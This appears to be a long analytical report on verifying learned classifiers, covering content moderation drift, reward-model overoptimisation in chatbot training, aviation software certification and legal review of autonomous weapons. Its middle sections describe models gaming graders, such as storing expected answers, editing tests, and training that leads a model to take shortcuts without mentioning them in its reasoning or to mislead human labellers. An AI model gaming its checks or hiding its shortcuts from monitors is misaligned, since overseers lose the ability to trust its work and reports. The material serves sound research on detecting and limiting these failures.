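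These classifiers can still be better than platforms' existing moderation. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged that 2.7% broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 with the full written policy had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. This comparison depends on only 27 rule-breaking posts, but Bluesky's system also missed many violations in a second sample, of posts similar to ones it had already labelled. Adding detailed rules to the policy roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, bringing it closer to the share humans flagged.

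OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than these models. It also warns that the models' written reasoning may not reflect the policy they were given, so reading it isn't a dependable way to check whether they followed an edit to the policy.

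Platforms can also edit examples instead of rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that judges new posts using a library of past cases. When the policy changes, people update the library without changing the models. They can read every case, but a learned model still determines which cases resemble a new post.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

To find concept drift, testers have to compare the classifier's answers with labels that follow the current rule. If a revision has reversed the right answer for 5% of posts, a random sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected post, by the rule of three. Real classifiers already make some mistakes, so testers need larger samples to detect an increase. In 200 posts, a classifier with a 2% error rate makes about 4 errors, and one whose error rate has risen to 7% makes about 14.

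If reviewers take six weeks to produce these labels and the platform checks the totals once a month, drift can continue for about ten weeks before anyone sees it. Appeals are a poor substitute because users mostly appeal removals. When a revision bans more content, the new errors are posts that wrongly stay up, and the people who posted them have no reason to complain.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a routine for checking a language model that labels posts. Policy specialists first label a reference set, and the team uses the model only if its labels are close enough to the specialists' labels. The team then repeats the comparison with new reference sets to catch changes in the policy, the content or the model.

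Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it regularly. If the scores change, the classifier must have changed, because the texts have not. This would have exposed Perspective's unannounced updates without any new labels. A fixed set can't reveal new slang, so platforms also need *drift tests* that compare recent posts with older ones. A sudden rise in the use of an unfamiliar word gives reviewers a reason to check whether it is an insult.

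Before releasing a new version, developers can run a *regression suite*, a stored set of cases with known right answers. After a policy edit, reviewers must first relabel the affected cases, or the old behaviour will still pass. They can also add pairs of posts that fall just on either side of the new boundary, and rewordings of the policy that shouldn't change any decisions. Because people choose these cases, passing them all doesn't establish an error rate for ordinary posts.

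Developers can also carry over part of an old error estimate by running both versions on the same fresh posts. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of posts on which the versions disagree

If the old version of a system is wrong on 1% of posts and the new version disagrees with it on 0.4%, the new version is wrong on at most 1.4%. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, and reviewers can label just the disputed posts to see which version is better. The 1.4% limit depends on the old error rate still being valid, so it doesn't hold if the right answers have changed.

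A *staged release* limits the harm from faults that these tests miss. The new version first runs without affecting anyone, then handles a small share of posts, then all of them. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day and the new version wrongly removes 1 in 10,000. While it handles 1% of posts, it wrongly removes 10 a day instead of 1,000. Weapons offer fewer chances to find faults this way, since Patriot batteries made only eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could still let new software classify live radar tracks for some months before connecting it to a launcher.

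Approvals can also have expiry dates. If monthly samples show an error rate rising from 1% by half a percentage point a month, and the platform tolerates 3%, the approval should last at most four months. If labels take six weeks to arrive, two and a half months is safer. A revised policy or a retrained model can change the error rate abruptly, so an approval should also name the versions of both and lapse when either changes. Perspective's users could not have set this condition because Jigsaw gave them no version number.

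## When something optimises against the concept

Sometimes a system's inputs change because someone is looking for the ones it gets wrong. An army paints its trucks to fool a camera, and a spammer rewrites a message until it gets past a filter. A training program does something similar when it adjusts a chatbot's weights until a reward model scores the answers higher. Nobody intends harm here, but the search is far more thorough than a spammer's because the program can try millions of answers and use every score.

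Testing on randomly drawn inputs measures how often the system fails by chance. The error rate can be much higher on inputs that someone picked because of the scores the system gave them.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and a reward model picks one. Each answer's score is its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the top score, or about 1.8.

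The same reward model has an average error of 0 on answers picked at random, so the overestimate comes entirely from choosing the top-scoring answer. Testers who checked random answers would find an error above 1.5 in about 7% of them, but more than 60% of top-scoring answers have an error that large.

Selection still helps. A quality of 1.8 is much better than the 0 expected from a random pick, though a perfect judge would have picked an answer with a quality of 2.5. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the top score averages about 5.4 and the winner's quality about 2.7, so quality keeps improving, but by half as much as the score.

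That result depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Errors are *heavy-tailed* when huge ones are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is about 1/*t*² for large *t*. The largest of 100 errors is then typically around 10, and the largest of 10,000 is around 100. True quality still follows the bell curve and rarely exceeds 4 even among 10,000 answers, so the winner is nearly always the answer with the largest error. Because the error is unrelated to quality, the winner's average quality falls back to near 0, and selecting from many answers loses the improvement gained by selecting from a few.

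This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward models make errors that random testing would seldom reveal. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, showed that meaningless strings found by optimisation scored higher than good answers on leading reward models, while random strings scored far lower.

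### From preferences to a trained chatbot

To build a reward model from labellers' choices between pairs of answers, developers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its activations into a single number, the reward *r*. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the usual way of connecting rewards to choices, the *Bradley-Terry formula*:

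P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, the formula gives an 88% chance that a labeller prefers A. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the labeller's choice. Here the loss is 0.13 if the labeller chose A and 2.13 if the labeller chose B. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs.

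The resulting reward model can score any text, including kinds that no labeller saw. Developers use it to train a second model, the chatbot, which researchers call the *policy*. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

To keep the policy from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a known formula for the policy that does best under this arrangement. For a given prompt, each answer's new probability is proportional to

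old probability × e^(*r*/β)

Suppose the starting model writes a certain bad answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10 points more than all the other answers, which have equal rewards. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the bad answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the best policy writes it about 2% of the time. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time.

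The labellers had little chance to prevent this. Even if they had compared 100,000 pairs of the starting model's answers to this one prompt, the bad answer would have had only an 18% chance of appearing. The reward model is likely to be most wrong where there are few labels to correct it, and training moves the policy towards whatever gets a high reward. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high reward generally goes with real quality early in training, but stronger optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the labelled data barely represented.

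Testers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it ranks a pair of answers as people did. This test can miss the danger even when the pairs include the bad answer, because it checks only the order of the scores. Doubling every reward doesn't change any ranking but affects the policy exactly as halving β does. Two reward models with identical accuracy could therefore produce one policy that writes the bad answer 2% of the time and another that does so 99.8% of the time.

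### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against those. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

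Some developers now use written criteria in place of a single learned score. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied training with *rubrics*, which list what a good answer to each question should contain or do. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Here *s*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion.

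In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, was trained on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered a separate set of medical questions that had rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded these answers. Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model that costs 20 times as much to run, and it wasn't used in training.

Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, it had fallen back to about 28%, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

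The stronger judge is also a model and can be wrong. If it were merely too strict, its score would be lower throughout, but it would not fall while the other judge's score rose. The two curves can't rule out that it made more mistakes as the answers became stranger, but the placeholder lists suggest that the answers did get worse.

### Removing one bias at a time

Once developers know which feature a policy is exploiting, they can penalise that feature. Reward models often favour long answers, for instance, and many published methods correct for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested such a penalty by training a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a leading reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran each version with four random seeds.

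| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the fix had succeeded. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that caveats add length, so a policy penalised for length drops them. Reward models also tend to favour answers that sound sure.

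A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 1 point for each standard deviation of confidence, and neither is related to quality. If both follow bell curves in the starting model's answers, with correlation ρ, then with β = 1 the best policy's average confidence is 1 + ρ standard deviations higher than the starting model's. The ρ appears because rewarding length also changes whatever is correlated with length. If developers remove the reward for length, average confidence rises by exactly 1 standard deviation.

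If longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ = −0.5, the fix doubles the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 1. If length and confidence are unrelated, the fix doesn't change the rise. If longer answers tend to be more confident, with ρ = 0.5, it reduces the rise from 1.5 to 1. The three cases have the same reward model and the same fix but different starting models, and a test that scores a fixed collection of answers doesn't use the starting model.

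Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fix that works, one that moves the pressure to another bias, and one that removes something valuable can all produce identical scores on a fixed test collection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. To tell these outcomes apart, testers have to examine what the policy writes before and after the fix, and measure other features as well as the one they corrected. They can still miss a shift to a feature they didn't measure.

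Few researchers collect this evidence. Of 30 published works on such fixes, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to show that the fix had removed a bias without shifting optimisation pressure to other features. Twelve reported better results from the trained policy but did not measure those features.

They also retested one published correction for length on five reward models. Across the whole collection of answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Training, however, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. When they made the same comparison, the four leading reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

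### Whether explicit rules hold up better

Replacing learned concepts with rules that people can read would not solve this problem, because opponents have exploited readable rules for as long as weapons have used them. For example, engineers clear pressure mines by pushing a heavy roller ahead of a vehicle. The roller presses hard enough to meet the mine's rule, so the mine explodes under an object that nobody meant to attack.

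Decoys use the same principle. Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards hot objects, so aircraft dropped burning flares. Radar detects reflected radio waves, so bombers in the Second World War released clouds of foil strips. A small metal reflector can also look like a much larger object on radar. The defender has to reproduce only the quantities the sensor measures, which usually costs far less than building another aircraft or ship. Defenders can also create false negatives by suppressing those quantities, for instance by shielding a hot engine.

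Missile designers responded to flares by adding conditions to the targeting rule, such as checking heat at more than one wavelength, and flare designers then tried to match those conditions as well. Because the rule was readable, engineers could work out why a flare had fooled a missile and what to change, but an opponent who learned the rule could also calculate what a decoy needed to do.

People who want to evade a content filter can try variations of a post and see which ones stay up, whether the filter is a word list or a trained classifier. A platform's miss rate on ordinary hateful posts therefore tends to understate its miss rate on posts written to evade the filter.

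Training against programmatic graders raises the same problem without an opponent. Developers often reward a model for code that passes a fixed set of tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of any list of numbers, and the grader tests it on five lists. A program that stores the five expected answers and returns the matching one gets full marks, though it can't find the median of any other list. If the model can also change files on the computer that runs the tests, it might edit the tests. Wang and colleagues include rewriting tests among the known ways models exploit their graders, and warn that programmatic graders are narrow even though their results are objective.

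An engineer who reads this grader can see before training starts that it uses the same five lists every time and that nothing prevents the model from changing them. The engineer can draw new lists at random for each attempt and store the tests where the model can't write. If a program then passes 300 random lists, the rule of three supports the claim that it fails on under 1% of such lists. A program with stored answers would almost certainly fail on the first list.

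The improved grader still checks only the conditions it has been given, so it would accept a function that takes an hour to run or that nobody can maintain, unless the engineer adds conditions for speed and maintainability.

Some explicit rules have almost no gap to exploit. An opponent could search indefinitely without finding a correctly tracked airliner that passes the air-defence speed gate. Similarly, a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line accepts only valid proofs, as long as the checker has no faults, so a model trained against it can't earn a reward with an invalid one. Developers still have to make sure they stated the theorem they meant.

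Rubrics mix the two kinds of rule. Anyone can read the criterion "well-organized", but a trained judge decides which answers meet it. Late in the medical run, the training judge marked about 40% of criteria as met that the stronger judge rejected. Because the criteria were written down, Yang, Guo and colleagues could at least see where the answers were weakest, which a single learned reward would not have shown them. In the science run, for example, the stronger judge found that the final answers met only 42% of the criteria that asked for a comparison.

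### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

Training can also make a problem harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted on the reasoning the model wrote before answering. A *shortcut* here means a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

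If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it took silently rose from about 11 to about 46. A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the most likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run.

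Developers who can read the formula for a reward can see whether it uses the model's written reasoning, and can remove that part if it does. The main benefit of an explicit reward is that people can find flaws by reading the formula and fix them by editing it. With a learned reward, they have to search for flaws, and retraining to fix one may introduce another.

But making a grader explicit doesn't make its holes rarer or harder to exploit. A five-list grader is easier to cheat than a good reward model, which would probably give a low score to a program full of stored answers. People who read the grader will also find only the holes they think of, and a training program that tries millions of answers may find others first.

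### How well the defences work

One defence is to average the scores of several reward models, called an *ensemble*. If four reward models make independent errors, averaging halves the standard deviation of the error. In the example with 100 answers, the winner's true quality rises from 1.8 to about 2.2, close to the 2.5 for a perfect judge. If all four make the same errors, the quality stays at 1.8.

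Models trained on the same labels tend to share errors, though retraining can also produce hidden differences between them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues get some of the benefit of an ensemble from one judge. At each training step, they drop a random part of each rubric, so no single criterion always counts towards the policy's reward. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Concentrating the reward on the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the medical score to 27.0%.

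Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. The medical peak was almost the same either way, at 31.5% and 31.2%. Each result comes from a single run.

A *causal reward model* is meant to separate the reasons for people's preferences from features that merely correlate with those preferences, such as length. In Yang, Yang and colleagues' version, the network divides its activations into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. An extra training objective discourages the second part from containing anything that predicts people's choices.

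Policies were trained against the causal model and three others, then tested on mathematics problems. The policy trained with the causal model answered 74.0% of familiar kinds of problem correctly and 89.6% of problems from other collections. The best alternative scored 72.5% and 88.5%, and the policy trained with a standard reward model scored more than 6 points below the causal model's policy on both.

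The researchers also tried to mislead the reward models by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and only 20% of the rejected ones. On familiar test data with the phrase added to some answers, the standard model was 11.4 points less accurate than when it was trained on clean data, but the causal model was only 1.7 points less accurate.

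These are good results, but "causal" overstates what the method can guarantee. Preference labels record what people chose, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that they aren't enough to fully identify which features caused the choice. If nearly all the preferred answers are long, length predicts the labels as well as quality does, and the first part of the network may contain both.

Developers can also limit how far they optimise by using a larger β or stopping early. In the example with the bad answer, raising β from 0.5 to 1 reduced that answer's frequency from 99.8% to 2%. But limiting optimisation also holds back real improvements.

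The KL penalty is also weak against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million answer by 1,000 points. If the policy learns to give that answer 1% of the time, the average reward rises by 10 points, but the KL divergence rises by only about 0.08. Even with β at 100, the penalty is only about 8 points, so the net reward still rises. Lamparth and colleagues note that theoretical results on limiting the policy are mixed, with two earlier papers showing that it can fail and another proving a guarantee for its own version of the limit.

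The case for collecting fresh labels on the trained policy's own answers is the strongest, because optimisation makes the reward model's mistakes common in those answers and therefore easy to sample. Before training, testers would have needed about 3 million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million answer. Once the policy writes it 2% of the time, they need about 140.

In the medical run, a developer who had the stronger judge grade new answers every 20 steps could have kept the version from step 240, which scored 31.2%, and discarded the later ones. That is better than the 30.1% average that dropping criteria achieved late in training. The true score is probably slightly lower than 31.2%, because the highest of about 30 noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The developer should grade the chosen version again on new questions.

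Developers can also add the fresh labels to the reward model's training data and continue training, but the policy will then move towards whatever mistakes remain, so they have to keep collecting labels. This also works only if the labellers can recognise a bad answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training can make people more likely to approve wrong answers. For such answers, more labels from the same people would reinforce the mistake, so developers need an independent check, such as running the code or looking up the fact.

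An army can't sample its enemy's decoys in the same way. It can build its own decoys and test its weapons against them, but it may not see a new enemy decoy until one of its missiles has hit the decoy.

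## Approval rules that assume a readable specification

Regulators must approve a new autopilot before an airline can use it, and many states have lawyers and senior officials review a new weapon. Many of these procedures date from a time when people wrote every rule a machine followed, so reviewers could ask to see those rules. Aviation has one of the most detailed of these procedures.

### Tracing aircraft software

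Developers of aircraft software usually seek approval by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. Suppose the software must warn the pilots when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. The developers break this requirement into smaller ones, such as comparing the measured height with 500, and write code and tests for each. They record every link between requirements, code and tests, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to its requirement.

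Tracing forward reveals requirements that the developers forgot to implement, and tracing backward reveals anything in the program that nobody asked for. The developers also run all the tests and record which lines of code ran. If a line never ran, they have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. For software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The wheels-up warning has two conditions, so this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each false in turn.

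Suppose the developers want a network to find the runway in pictures from a camera. The program that runs the network is short and repeatedly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. The developers can trace its lines to requirements such as "multiply the inputs by the weights in this file". A single picture can make every line run, so a test can meet the requirement to run every line without showing whether the network can find a runway in the rain.

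Everything specific to runways is in the network's weights. DO-178C lets developers check a data file separately from the code, but they have to specify which values it may contain. They can do this for a file of runway lengths, but nobody can say what a particular weight should be, except the number that training produced. A weight also doesn't serve any one requirement. Changing it can shift the scores of many unrelated pictures, so a table linking requirements to weights would have a tick in nearly every cell.

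### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute *learning assurance*. Developers set requirements for the network's operating conditions, the data and the training process, all of which they can still inspect.

For the runway network, the developers would first describe the operating domain, for example daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, and a paved runway between 500 metres and five kilometres ahead. The data must cover this domain and have correct labels, and the developers must keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. They record how they designed and trained the network, measure its performance on new pictures, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. In flight, a monitor checks that conditions are still inside the domain.

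Forward tracing is still possible in a different form. A requirement to work in light rain can be traced to a set of rainy pictures, and a reviewer can see if there are none. But covering every combination of conditions takes a lot of pictures. A domain with five conditions at four levels each has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing 300 pictures of each, enough to support a claim that the error rate is under 1% if the network makes no mistakes, takes about 307,000 pictures.

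Learning assurance has no full substitute for backward tracing. If every runway in the collection had fresh white paint, the network might have learned to detect white paint. A reviewer checking the five conditions would not discover this, because nobody listed paint among them.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency consulted on its first regulatory proposal for AI from November 2025 to February 2026. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard for the machine learning development process, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. The draft covers models that developers train and then freeze before use, so the weights can't change in flight.

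### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The ICRC argues that reviewers can do this for an autonomous weapon only if they can understand, predict and explain how it works. They can read a mine's 150 kg threshold, just as the Tornado inquiry could read Patriot's criteria, but for a camera-guided drone they have training records and test results instead. The ICRC adds that states must repeat the review when a modification, including one from machine learning, changes how a weapon selects targets. Retraining can change a network's output for any picture, so states might have to repeat the review after almost every retraining.

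The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it also reviews its weapons. Its main policy on autonomy dates from 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), includes a flow chart for determining whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials. These officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, with exceptions for some systems, such as supervised ones that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

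The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists some of the directive's requirements. Testers must evaluate both hardware and software, the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and training must cover what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions. An army could meet all of these without a readable target rule. For instance, operators might learn from tests that a recogniser fails in fog without knowing how it recognises a tank.

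The 2012 version did assume a readable specification. After a software change, testers had to look for changes in the weapon's "state transition matrix", a table of the states it can be in, such as searching or attacking, and what makes it switch between them. For a drone, one entry might be "switch from searching to attacking when the recogniser reports a tank". Retraining the recogniser can change which pictures trigger an attack without changing the table.

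On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes. This would help reviewers, because the recogniser may run on a different machine from the one that carries the explosive.

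A press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing. Shorter testing would weaken the verification of a learned recogniser more than that of a mine, which needs only a few test loads.

### The ICRC's argument for a ban

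The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Its case against opaque ones has five steps:

1. The law prohibits weapons that people can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires.
2. People have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't hand that judgement to a machine.
3. An autonomous weapon picks its targets after someone activates it, so its user must judge every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period of use.
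4. The user can do this only by understanding the sensors, the target profile, the likely errors and the effects of enemy deception well enough to predict what may trigger a strike.
5. Opaque functioning can make such predictions impossible, and using the weapon is then "tantamount to blind firing".

The ICRC concludes that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It names weapons that incorporate machine learning among the likely examples.

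Step 5 is most convincing for a weapon that keeps learning during an attack, a case the ICRC stresses, because the weapon's behavior may no longer match earlier test results. A network with fixed weights doesn't have this problem. It gives the same answer to the same picture every time, apart from small rounding effects, but nobody can list all the pictures it would accept.

The argument may also rule out fixed networks, depending on how much prediction the law requires. The ICRC writes that activating a weapon without knowing what other objects could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. Read strictly, this excludes any learned recogniser used where unknown objects might appear. Elsewhere, the ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects with only "a reasonable degree of certainty", and test results can provide some of that certainty.

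Another part of the ICRC's case does not depend on opacity. If an army borrows a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck is a lawful target only while it is being used that way. A written rule about shape and heat can't detect the change in use, and neither can a network if the truck looks the same. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which makes sense for both hand-specified and learned profiles. It notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match a submarine's signature, while trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily match a profile meant for soldiers' trucks.

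### Whether testing can replace understanding

One reply to the ICRC is that people can predict how something will behave without knowing how it works inside. A commander can't inspect a soldier's brain, but can find out from exercises how well the soldier recognises vehicles. The ICRC's own comparison with guided bombs partly supports this reply. The ICRC says users need to know whether a bomb follows GPS or a laser, because an enemy can interfere with GPS signals or block a laser with smoke. Users need this information to predict when the bomb will fail, and testers can learn a good deal about when a network fails without interpreting its weights.

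They can learn it only for conditions they think to test, though, and an enemy will look for others.

A second reply is that a learned recogniser may be much better at sparing civilians. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles heavy enough to set off an anti-vehicle mine use a road, and a drone's recogniser would mistake 1 in 1,000 of them for targets. The drone would misidentify 0.2 vehicles on average, while any of the 200 would set off the mine by driving over it. A reviewer who approved only the mine, because its rule is readable, could be choosing the weapon that is more dangerous to civilians.

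But the army can also use the mine's readable rule to decide what precautions to take. It knows that a bus can set off the mine, so it can fence off the road. International rules on mines already include requirements for fencing and monitoring. If nobody knows which civilian vehicles the drone would mistake for tanks, the army can't keep just those away. It has to keep out all civilian vehicles or accept a risk that it can estimate only from tests. The ICRC takes the stricter course and proposes allowing autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians.

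### The duty to verify targets

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) disputes steps 2 and 3. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the right one.

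Israel's Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, shows how people and machines can share these tasks. Before launch, people decide which hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and store their signals in a library. The Harpy flies to a chosen area, compares any radar signal it detects with the library, and dives at the source if the signal matches. Little is left to interpret because the signal defines the category.

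Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, which uses deep learning to recognise targets. People would still choose the target categories, such as mobile air-defence systems, but the weapon would search for them using learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. The wider the proxy gap between those features and the legal category, the less reliably the weapon would verify targets.

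Verification applies to the particular object under attack. Nobody has identified that object when someone activates either weapon, so Sari argues that the user can't yet complete the duty. If people alone could make the legal judgements involved, every weapon that chose its own targets, including the Harpy, would be unlawful, and the ICRC doesn't claim this. In Sari's view, the law allows a machine to perform these tasks if it can do them well enough. Other things being equal, people must perform them if they could feasibly do so more reliably than the machine.

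The ICRC could reply that a user who knows the Harpy can accept only lawful targets has in effect judged every strike in advance. A readable signature can come close to showing that the Harpy accepts only lawful targets, although an enemy might transmit a copied radar signal from a civilian building. A learned recogniser supports only an estimated error rate. Sari's account deals better with learned recognisers, because the duty is to make every feasible effort, and attackers can do that and still make a mistake.

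The law doesn't set a maximum error rate for testers to use. Sari reports that Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom treats a possible civilian as a civilian only if there is "substantial doubt" about their status. Of these standards, only Norway's comes close to a number.

These standards also can't be applied to a recogniser alone, because the chance that a match is a lawful target depends on what else is nearby. Suppose a recogniser accepts 90% of tanks and 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. Among 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it would accept an average of 9 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about 98% of its matches would be tanks. Among 1 tank and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would accept an average of 0.9 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles, so only about 31% would be tanks. The same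 weapon would pass Norway's test in the first place and fail it in the second, so approval has to cover where the weapon is used as well as the weapon itself.

Sari suggests that a machine can give people the benefit of the doubt by holding fire when its confidence is below a set level. This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and in the US Air Force's experimental target-recognition program it was not.

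Sari and the ICRC agree more about weapons that adapt. Sari warns that if a weapon could adjust its own target features or its required level of certainty, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying a person's legal decision or making a new one. Together, their arguments are a good case for freezing the weights and limiting where and how long a weapon operates, but a weaker one for banning every learned recogniser, since a fixed recogniser in a well-surveyed area may be more predictable in practice than a simple signature used on a busy road.

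### What states decided in Geneva

States had a chance to settle some of this in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Sari reports that an expert group's June draft called for the critical functions of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft set no standard for "adequately", so states could still have disagreed about whether good test results were enough.

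The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that the convention's 128 member states take such decisions by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the week. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Early on the final Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.

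The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left open what it will contain and whether it will be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards this as a failure that gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules in this forum. States still have no agreed rule on learned target profiles, so each has to apply existing law through its own reviews.

### Content classifiers in the EU

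Platforms in the EU don't need approval before they use a content classifier. The Digital Services Act sets no maximum error rate, but it requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. They must also give users reasons for removing a post, including whether software was involved, and qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. The largest platforms have to assess the risks from their services every year, taking their moderation systems into account, and pay for an independent audit.

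None of these duties depends on a readable rule, so platforms can meet them with a learned classifier. But the Act leaves them considerable freedom in how they measure accuracy, which is one reason the published figures are hard to compare.

### Assurance cases

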